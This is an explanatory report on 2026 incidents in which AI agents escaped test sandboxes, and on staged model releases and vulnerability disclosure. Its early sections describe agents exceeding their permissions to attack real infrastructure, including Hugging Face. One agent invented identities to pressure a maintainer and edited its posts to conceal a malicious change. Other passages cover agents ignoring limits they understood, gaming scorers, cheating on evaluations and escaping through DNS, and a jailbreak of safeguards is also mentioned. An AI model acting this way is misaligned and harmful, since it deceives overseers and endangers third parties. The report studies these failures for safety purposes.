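In late July, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. The agents didn't have to find a way out, because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, which the agents took on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the runs.

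Most of them belonged to a single campaign. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, some containing harmful code.

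People outside AISI limited the damage. A maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says the outcome in several cases depended on people being vigilant, rather than on a technical barrier.

AISI's general security monitoring caught the incident before anyone supervising the test did. On the morning of 28 July, it flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. OpenAI's staff also had an alarm, on 27 June, but they did not shut their tests down until more than three weeks later.

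### Do instructions keep an agent inside?

AISI hadn't told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. According to Out-Law, AISI's longer technical report lists this among the possible causes, along with the disabled safeguards. AISI explains that such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models that their developers had trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the scope of the task. But the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

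Some evidence suggests that instructions help. After its own incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. But if 1,000 agents would otherwise have attacked such infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten that did, and in July one agent's discoveries quickly became available to hundreds of others.

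An agent can also understand a limit and ignore it. METR documents agents that recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined the attack anyway. OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to some training tasks that rewarded agents for getting the right result through tools they weren't meant to use. This kind of probing became more common as training went on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

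### Why the rates can't be compared

The table sets the three best-documented cases side by side.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's July review | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How agents got online | Unknown flaws in a permitted service | Connection left open by mistake | Deliberate permission |
| Scale | About 700 agents in the attack | 6 runs out of 141,006 | 10 runs out of 122 |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, searching old records | AISI's security team |
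| Time to discovery | 12 days from 8 July | About 3 months for the earliest case | Up to 3 days |
| Harm | Servers, credentials and private code compromised at Hugging Face | Three organisations breached; malicious package ran on 15 systems | Attempts against real people; no resulting harm found |

Anthropic's three incidents involved six bad runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI had ten out of 122, or 8.2%, a rate about 1,900 times as high. Almost none of that gap is evidence that one organisation tests more safely than the other.

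Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any distinct action outside the scope of the test, whether or not it worked. The models' most serious attempts in AISI's tests failed, so AISI's total might be close to zero under Anthropic's standard. Anthropic's total would probably be higher under AISI's standard, because it would include failed attempts.

The runs also differed. Anthropic's 141,006 were all the runs it reviewed in which Claude could have reached the internet. In the three incidents, Claude's instructions said that it couldn't. AISI's 122 runs were attempts at one difficult challenge, with the internet openly available. Mythos 5 had nine of the ten bad runs, out of 43 it made, a rate of about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one bad run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44 between them.

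AISI's runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages and working accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 4.5% to 14.4%, but because they weren't, the uncertainty is larger. The same problem makes it hard to calculate a rate for OpenAI, where agents recruited each other through the message board.

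A low rate isn't very reassuring when a company runs so many tests. At a rate of 1 break-in per 23,500 runs, and with the same fault in place, 10,000 more independent runs would have about a 35% chance of producing at least one more break-in.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and removed the package store from its research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the damage. Its new design runs risky code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so an agent that breaks through the first still has to get through the second. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and a tool for stopping every test of a given kind at once. A faster way to stop tests wouldn't have helped on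 27 June, when staff could have stopped the run but decided not to. OpenAI's plan to centralise its incident response addresses that problem more directly.

Despite these changes, another escape had happened by late September, about a month after OpenAI published its plan. Green notes that OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. The escape shows that agents were still finding openings that people had overlooked. It doesn't show that the new design is bad, since OpenAI was still building parts of it.

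Anthropic promised closer monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on systems run by outside partners, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring that can block actions, and a review of its test design. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had made all three changes by 1 October and was able to resume most of its testing.

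The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. The US government lifted the block in October, and Britain's AISI is now testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

There are still no binding standards for these sandboxes. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help developers agree on good practice that could later become formal standards, but says it isn't trying to impose requirements. Since 2024 it has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case for OpenAI's sandbox would have had to state that agents couldn't reach the internet through the package store. When the team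 saw them do so in May, it would have known that the argument had failed and that testing should stop until somebody repaired it.

### The scientists' open letter

On 13 October a group of scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called for stricter measures in an open letter. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatures from 34 countries, and InfoCom later counted 499. The signatories recommend that organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks "initially default to air gapping" them. They also want an international body to set standards for safer ways of giving such models access to the outside world. Organisations would report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

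An air gap would have prevented all the outside harm described above. It wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from taking over the package store or exchanging messages, because both happened inside OpenAI's systems. The agent's tools run in the sandbox, but the model usually runs on a large cluster elsewhere. The link between them is another possible way out, so an organisation would have to isolate the cluster as well. Customers couldn't reach an air-gapped model over the internet, so this recommendation is much easier to apply to testing than to deployment.

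The recommendation on reporting has the most direct support from the events of 2026. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, and it found break-ins at three organisations, at least two of which hadn't noticed. Anthropic might not have searched if OpenAI had kept quiet. Voluntary disclosure also puts pressure on outside reviewers. The researchers who reviewed the OpenAI incident write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. A duty to report would ease that pressure, since a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by staying silent. METR itself wants independent investigators to look for root causes, including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root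 cause investigations* adds that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

If shared standards led every developer to build the same approved sandbox, a single flaw could make them all fail. A standard that specifies what a sandbox must withstand but leaves the choice of software open would reduce this risk.

### Badly built or outgrown?

According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Much of the record supports him. Anthropic's machines had an internet connection they weren't supposed to have, and Claude got into real companies' systems with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. AISI itself created the opening in its sandbox. OpenAI gave many agents the same login for the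 package store and ignored warnings for weeks. As Green points out, it also rebuilt the store after the July crash without fixing a weeks-old flaw in the underlying operating system. Agents used a publicly known flaw in that operating system on 19 July to gain more control.

Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models are. The order of events makes that seem unlikely, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

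The engineering explanation is weaker for what happened in OpenAI's package store, where the agents found several flaws that nobody had known about. Careful staff would have stopped the tests sooner, but they couldn't have patched those flaws beforehand. After OpenAI closed the routes it had discovered, the agents found another in about a day. Hundreds of them worked in parallel and shared what they learned, and according to METR they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

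The two views are also less opposed than they sound, because whether a sandbox is well built depends on the models it has to contain. AISI says that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Its own work had given it reasons to reconsider. In April, according to its summaries, an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned actions began, AISI published its finding that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations.

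These cases don't show whether capable agents could also escape a sandbox designed with them in mind. None of the sandboxes was air-gapped, and the most isolated one depended on a single shared service, which the agents used to get software, communicate with each other and escape. If engineering is the main problem, escapes should become rare as developers adopt independent layers of protection and test them. If agents are becoming too capable for sandboxes to contain, escapes will continue through unknown flaws, even where staff follow every rule. OpenAI's September escape is slight evidence for the second view, but it is only one case, and the system was half-finished.

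### Can a test be realistic without the internet?

The main argument against cutting test machines off from the internet is that the results would be misleading. Real attackers look things up and download tools. A model tested without internet access may score badly, and its developer may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI gave its agents internet access for this reason, but it wants finer network controls that would keep some of the realism.

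Testers can get some of this realism without a live connection. They can copy software packages and reference pages onto the isolated network beforehand and build imitation companies for the agent to attack. Such copies go out of date and never include everything an agent might want. This probably matters little for downloading common tools, but it matters more when testing whether an agent can deceive people, because a simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one.

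A live internet connection can also spoil a test's results. Kimi K3 copied answers from GitHub, so its score didn't show what it could do by itself. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to trick the scorer instead of attacking the software they were given. That revealed a great deal about how they behave, but ExploitGym was designed to measure how well they can attack software.

A realistic simulation is another reason to isolate the test machine from the internet. The more closely the simulation resembles the internet, the less safe it is to rely on an agent to tell the two apart if they are connected. Claude attacked a real company partly because it had the same name as the fictional one, and AISI still can't say for certain when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

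AISI has since shown that a simulation can reveal the behaviour that caused its own incident. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks were simulated, so no real maintainer had to notice them.

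## Does restricting access to a model work?

Since 2019, several developers have limited access to models they considered dangerous. These limits delayed wider access by a few days to several months, and outsiders often got around them early. When developers gave the weights to trusted people, a leak ended the restriction permanently. People also gained access without permission to models kept on servers the developers controlled, but the developers could then cut off access or add safeguards.

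The forum post *Staged release* notes that the term has become vaguer since 2019. It can now mean starting with a weaker version, a small number of users, or some functions switched off, and developers have tried all three.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four versions but released only the smallest, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts on social media. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

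*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI used the nine months to study the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones, and gave four academic partners early access under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news articles, choosing the most readable ones from each model's output. Readers found articles from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for both larger versions, which was similar to real *New York Times* articles. By this measure, releasing the full model added little danger once the 774-million version was public.

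OpenAI also worked on detecting text written by GPT-2. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of the model and 74% for the largest. OpenAI made a better detector by retraining another language model, and it was right about 95% of the time for the largest version. Half the text in these tests came from GPT-2. On an ordinary website, less of the text would, so a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false.

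The feared misuse mostly didn't appear. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but only a few explicit plans and no malicious code. It attributed the discussion to media attention after its own announcement, which makes the warning an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. These findings are weak evidence about governments and skilled criminals, whom OpenAI couldn't observe. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills.

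People could use a copy of OpenAI's model before the company lifted its restriction. In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before published a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the published code of a similar model, Grover, and collected their own training text. The replica performed similarly to the original on most of their tests. The team argued that many others could build such a replica, and that models like this were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

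Another student, at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI's control of the model therefore depended partly on the decisions of people outside the company. The Brown group tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators and failed, while OpenAI says it was largely unable to find out how replication efforts were going. OpenAI concluded that once it had described the model and released smaller versions, it couldn't rely on secrecy, because motivated people could reproduce the rest.

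The GPT-2 replica appeared about six months after OpenAI's announcement. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the fears about misinformation overblown.

### When the weights leak

Copying a model's weights takes much less effort than training a replica. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

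In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, under a non-commercial licence meant to support research while preventing misuse. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights publicly. Anyone could then run the models without accepting the licence, so LLaMA was in effect open-weight from then on.

Solaiman and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that each additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely. OpenAI had only four partners and negotiated at length with each. A scheme for researchers everywhere can't stay that small, so it needs some other protection, such as keeping the weights on servers the developer controls.

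### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic let partners in Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview through its platform or three large cloud services, but didn't give them the weights. Anthropic said it restricted access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release other models of the same class after trying out new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

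Outsiders reportedly began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that a small group on the chat service Discord got in through the systems of an Anthropic contractor. A contractor's employee appears to have helped. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

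Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, two weeks after the access began. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests it learned of the problem from journalists. It had found no evidence that the group had got beyond the contractor's systems. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group still had access then and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

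David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each of 2,000 people had only a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%. Lindner also believes that China must already have had access. He offered no evidence, but this would be hard to rule out because a spy agency would keep its access secret.

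The breach was still less serious than the LLaMA leak. The Discord group could send questions to Mythos Preview only while the connection worked, and each question risked detection. Anthropic had restricted the model to give defenders a head start, and access by a handful of curious users didn't remove that lead. But the restriction failed on its first day against people who apparently meant no harm, so Anthropic can't have had much assurance that it would stop malicious users.

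Anthropic nevertheless had good reasons to admit more partners. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so, and required each to meet its security standards first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need advanced cyber tools. The 200 or so partners were at most 0.1% of that number. Admitting all of them would do much more for defence, but access would then hardly be restricted.

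### Fable 5 and its suspension

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with the same underlying capabilities, to the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first widespread release from the more powerful class. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

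A week earlier, Anthropic had written that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require very robust safeguards, and that it hadn't yet built them and didn't know of any other developer that had. Releasing Fable 5 was consistent with this because the model didn't offer the public those cyber capabilities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Safeguards have to be precise to let people use a dangerous skill only for good purposes. Because Anthropic was withholding the skill, it could use broad safeguards and accept that they would block many harmless requests.

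Fable 5 was on the market for three days. On 12 June the US government prohibited foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

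The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the demonstration code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

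Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others with access to the report could check its claim. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. The Amazon report would then be weak evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, though it still shows that thousands of hours of testing before release missed a gap in the safeguards.

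Access returned in steps. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day, after 19 days without it. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

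The suspension shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model, which Meta could not have done with LLaMA. The restriction was crude, though. The government wanted to keep foreign attackers out, but the order also cut off American users and the defenders in Project Glasswing.

Anthropic now proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria before deciding how to respond: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the system. A shared score could prevent another suspension over a minor jailbreak, provided governments trust the companies that calculate it.

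### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI also restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra when it released the model. In August it slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI still planned to release the model broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

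In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Vetting users can keep a model away from criminals, but it wouldn't have solved this problem, because even an honest customer can't safely use an agent that exceeds its permissions.

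Some employees think this problem now affects the most advanced models generally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe the companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than their public ones. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. The sources say staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and disagree about whether researchers can fix the problem, but their concern is consistent with OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

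Anthropic told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The year's events support this, since unreleased OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face before any customer could have misused them.

A company may also use an unreleased model for much of its own work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic uses "heavily" for coding, agent tasks and generating data, but doesn't plan to sell. Anthropic says it routinely trains experimental models that it never intends to release, so the lack of a release date isn't evidence that Model 2 is especially dangerous. The code Model 2 writes could still have effects outside the company. If Anthropic trains other models on data that Model 2 generates, they might also pick up some of its traits, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

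Anthropic is also less sure than before about what such a model can do. In its August risk report, it wrote that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' capabilities. Citing the cyber incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

Mills reports that companies could keep their strongest models to themselves and give outsiders access only through specialised products, for example in science or mathematics. This would make misuse harder because outsiders could not use the models freely, but somebody would still have to check the outputs and control what the models did inside the companies.

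### How much time does a restriction buy?

The table shows the restrictions that have failed or given way to a wider release.

| Model | What the developer restricted | What ended or got round the restriction | Time from announcement or first release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, largest version | The weights | A replica by outsiders | About 6 months |
| GPT-2, largest version | The weights | OpenAI's own full release | 9 months |
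| Stable Diffusion | The weights | A leak | 12 days |
| LLaMA | The weights, except for approved researchers | A leak | About a week |
| Mythos Preview | Hosted access, except for partners | Unauthorised use through a contractor | Less than a day |
| Mythos Preview | Hosted access, except for partners | Public release of Fable 5, with cyber functions blocked | 9 weeks |

These times don't show when dangerous capabilities became widely available. The Discord group's access didn't make Mythos Preview available to every criminal, and Fable 5 was designed to block the cyber functions that had worried Anthropic. For a model like Mythos Preview, the head start ends when someone releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards.

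Restricting access to a model would most clearly stop working if an equally capable model were released with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards from such a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, these estimates imply that an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November.

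Anthropic expected slightly more time. In April it thought other companies would release similarly capable models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In June it gave a range of six to 12 months, or December 2026 to June 2027. Both forecasts cover other AI companies whether or not they publish their models' weights.

These figures don't guarantee how long the gap will be for a particular model. An average may underestimate the lead of a model that made an unusually large advance. Withholding a model may also lengthen the gap, because competitors can't study its answers or train on them. But theft of the weights could end the head start immediately.

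Defenders can do useful work in a few months. By 21 April, for example, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Organisations with access can scan their most important software, test their networks with simulated attacks, and check new code before they release it. They can also automate attack detection, which will still be useful when attackers have better models.

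A four-month head start is tight even for patching. Anthropic says that finding flaws is no longer the main bottleneck, and that checking, reporting and fixing them takes longer. Its disclosure rules allow 135 days, which is more than four months. If the head start lasts seven months, or about 213 days, maintainers get the full 135 days only for flaws reported in the first 78, and users still have to install the patches after that.

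Larger repairs will take longer than any of these estimates. Anthropic suggests using AI to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, but says that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years. Restricting one model can give defenders time to fix the worst flaws in widely used software, but not enough time to replace that software.

### Are the warnings publicity?

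Some critics suspect that companies call their models dangerous to advertise them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released* quotes the complaint that talking up a model's dangers highlights how capable it is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of its Mythos model "fear-based marketing". The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that both companies keep releasing larger models and preparing to sell shares while warning of the risks.

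The companies benefit from looking powerful, and the harms that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 hardly appeared, which is a reason for scepticism. The case for restricting Mythos Preview is better because outsiders could check some of the claims. OpenBSD and Mozilla fixed real flaws that the model had found. Less than five months after Altman's remark, OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions for much the same reason. That makes it less likely that the danger was invented for publicity, though it doesn't show that either company's motives were pure.

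Cost may also have influenced Anthropic's decision. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the view that the cost of running Mythos Preview was another obstacle to its release. Anthropic had described the model as very expensive to serve and wanted to make it more efficient first. When Fable 5 returned in July, most subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and after a week they had to pay extra, which suggests that computing costs were still a constraint. Even if the danger was real, safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

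Warnings can be harmful if they draw attention to a way of misusing a model. OpenAI's experience in 2019 suggests this attention can fade, since discussion of misusing GPT-2 had declined by mid-May. Publicity about Mythos Preview did more direct harm, because it gave a target to the Discord group, which existed to find out about unreleased models.

### Do small improvements need stages?

*Staged release* argues that a new model is rarely much better than the last, so there is usually little reason to release it gradually. Staging seems superfluous if the developer also tests its models well, protects them against jailbreaks and monitors for misuse. The post makes an exception for models close to the point where a modest improvement could enable catastrophic misuse, and considers staging more important when a developer's other precautions are poor.

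GPT-2 supports the general argument because the full model's articles were barely more convincing than those of the 774-million-parameter version. Withholding the full model from August to November therefore probably achieved little. Mythos Preview fits the exception, since it could find serious software flaws that years of human review had missed. Understanding AI describes it as the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer delayed general release for fear of disrupting society.

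The other precautions were also imperfect in 2026. Fable 5's safeguards had a gap, though perhaps a harmless one, and agents escaped several test sandboxes. By the post's reasoning, these failures strengthen the case for starting with a small group of users.

A developer also has to know that an improvement is small before it can skip the stages, and this is becoming harder to establish. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer showed gains for Model 2, though the company could see that the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Small improvements can also add up to a dangerous one without any single release seeming to need special care. A fixed threshold such as OpenAI's "critical" level handles this accumulation better than a comparison with the previous model, because it applies to total ability, but it still depends on tests that can detect when a model has crossed it.

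The case for staged release is stronger for models with open weights, even when the improvement is small, because the developer can't correct a mistake after release. A commenter on the post argues that staged release implies holding back the weights at first.

### Who gets access first?

Restricted access tends to favour large firms. Project Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. Lindner warns that smaller companies may suffer most from AI-assisted attacks, because they could struggle to keep up as the attacks become more complex. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues warned that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with little computing power and create commercial conflicts of interest.

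Anthropic reasonably chose to start where a successful attack would do the most damage. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small company benefits when a partner fixes an operating system or browser the company uses, but nobody in the programme will check the software the company wrote for itself.

Anthropic also tried to help organisations with less money. It offered up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and let open-source maintainers apply for access. In October it replaced the partnership with a verification programme that has three levels of access, each covering its latest models and future ones. This resembles Solaiman and colleagues' 2019 suggestion to vet people once and then let them use several models on the same terms. The programme should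 help smaller security teams, though how much depends on whom Anthropic approves.

A developer that chooses who gets early access can also influence what outsiders report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes letting a neutral board choose instead, partly so that auditors needn't fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that a partner can find an embarrassing problem and make it known. But Amazon is a huge company that sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, and a small research group might be more cautious. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body could eventually take over large projects like Glasswing, but in October Anthropic was still running the verification programme itself.

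Keeping a model internal mainly favours its developer, because no one else can use it for research or defence. Outsiders also find it harder to check what the model does. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It described this as testing before broad release, so it's unclear whether the promise covers a model like Model 2, which Anthropic may use for months without ever releasing.

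## How are dangerous findings released in stages?

A developer that restricts a model still has to decide what to do with the software flaws the model finds. Under coordinated disclosure, the developer tells the software's maintainers first, then everyone else on a schedule. Anthropic's programme for open-source software (software whose code anyone can read) is a well-documented example, because the company publishes running totals.

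### The 90-day and 45-day rules

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) adopts the software industry's usual 90-day deadline. If the maintainer hasn't released a patch by then, Anthropic aims to publish anyway. If there is a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it.

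| What the maintainer does | When full details would normally appear |
| --- | --- |
| Releases a patch on day 14 | Day 59 |
| Releases a patch on day 90 | Day 135 |
| Gets a 14-day extension and releases a patch on day 104 | Day 149 |
| Releases no patch | Day 90 |

Without a deadline, a maintainer could leave a flaw unfixed for years while users didn't know they were at risk. But a rigid deadline can expose users just before a fix arrives. According to Tech Brew, Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 after Google disclosed a flaw under a strict 90-day rule. Anthropic therefore offers the extension to maintainers who are making progress. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and the deadline still applies. When attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or other protection within seven days, because secrecy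 no longer protects anyone from those attackers.

In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, argues that these rules seem to conflict. In one passage Anthropic promises details after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever comes first, but in another it promises to wait 45 days after the patch. The two are compatible if Anthropic announces the flaw with the patch and holds back only the technical details, but the policy doesn't state this explicitly.

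The 45 days also protect users less than they seem to, because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, as the OpenBSD one did. Working back from a patch to an attack used to take skill and time, but models like Mythos Preview make it much easier.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026. They cover findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
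| --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw, so some of the 37,966 candidates will be false alarms. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritises the ones that look most serious, so the rate may be lower for the rest.

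Review is slow because people do it. Six outside firms reproduce each problem, judge how severe it is and write a report. When Anthropic tested the Firefox browser, for example, three of its researchers checked the first flaw. Anthropic says that by the time they had submitted it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one.

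Reporting is slow too. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some were duplicates of known bugs or bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. In May, Anthropic also wrote that several maintainers were severely short of time, partly because of a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from elsewhere, and that some had asked the company to slow down.

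Other maintainers, like Mozilla, want unchecked findings sent straight to them. Under Anthropic's March 2026 policy, a human researcher would generally confirm every report before it was sent. By November, 63% of reports had gone directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Maintainers get the information sooner this way, but they have to weed out the false alarms themselves.

A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they may have many such flaws to fix at once. Counts of patched open-source flaws are probably too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Companies fixing their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

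### What builds up while flaws wait

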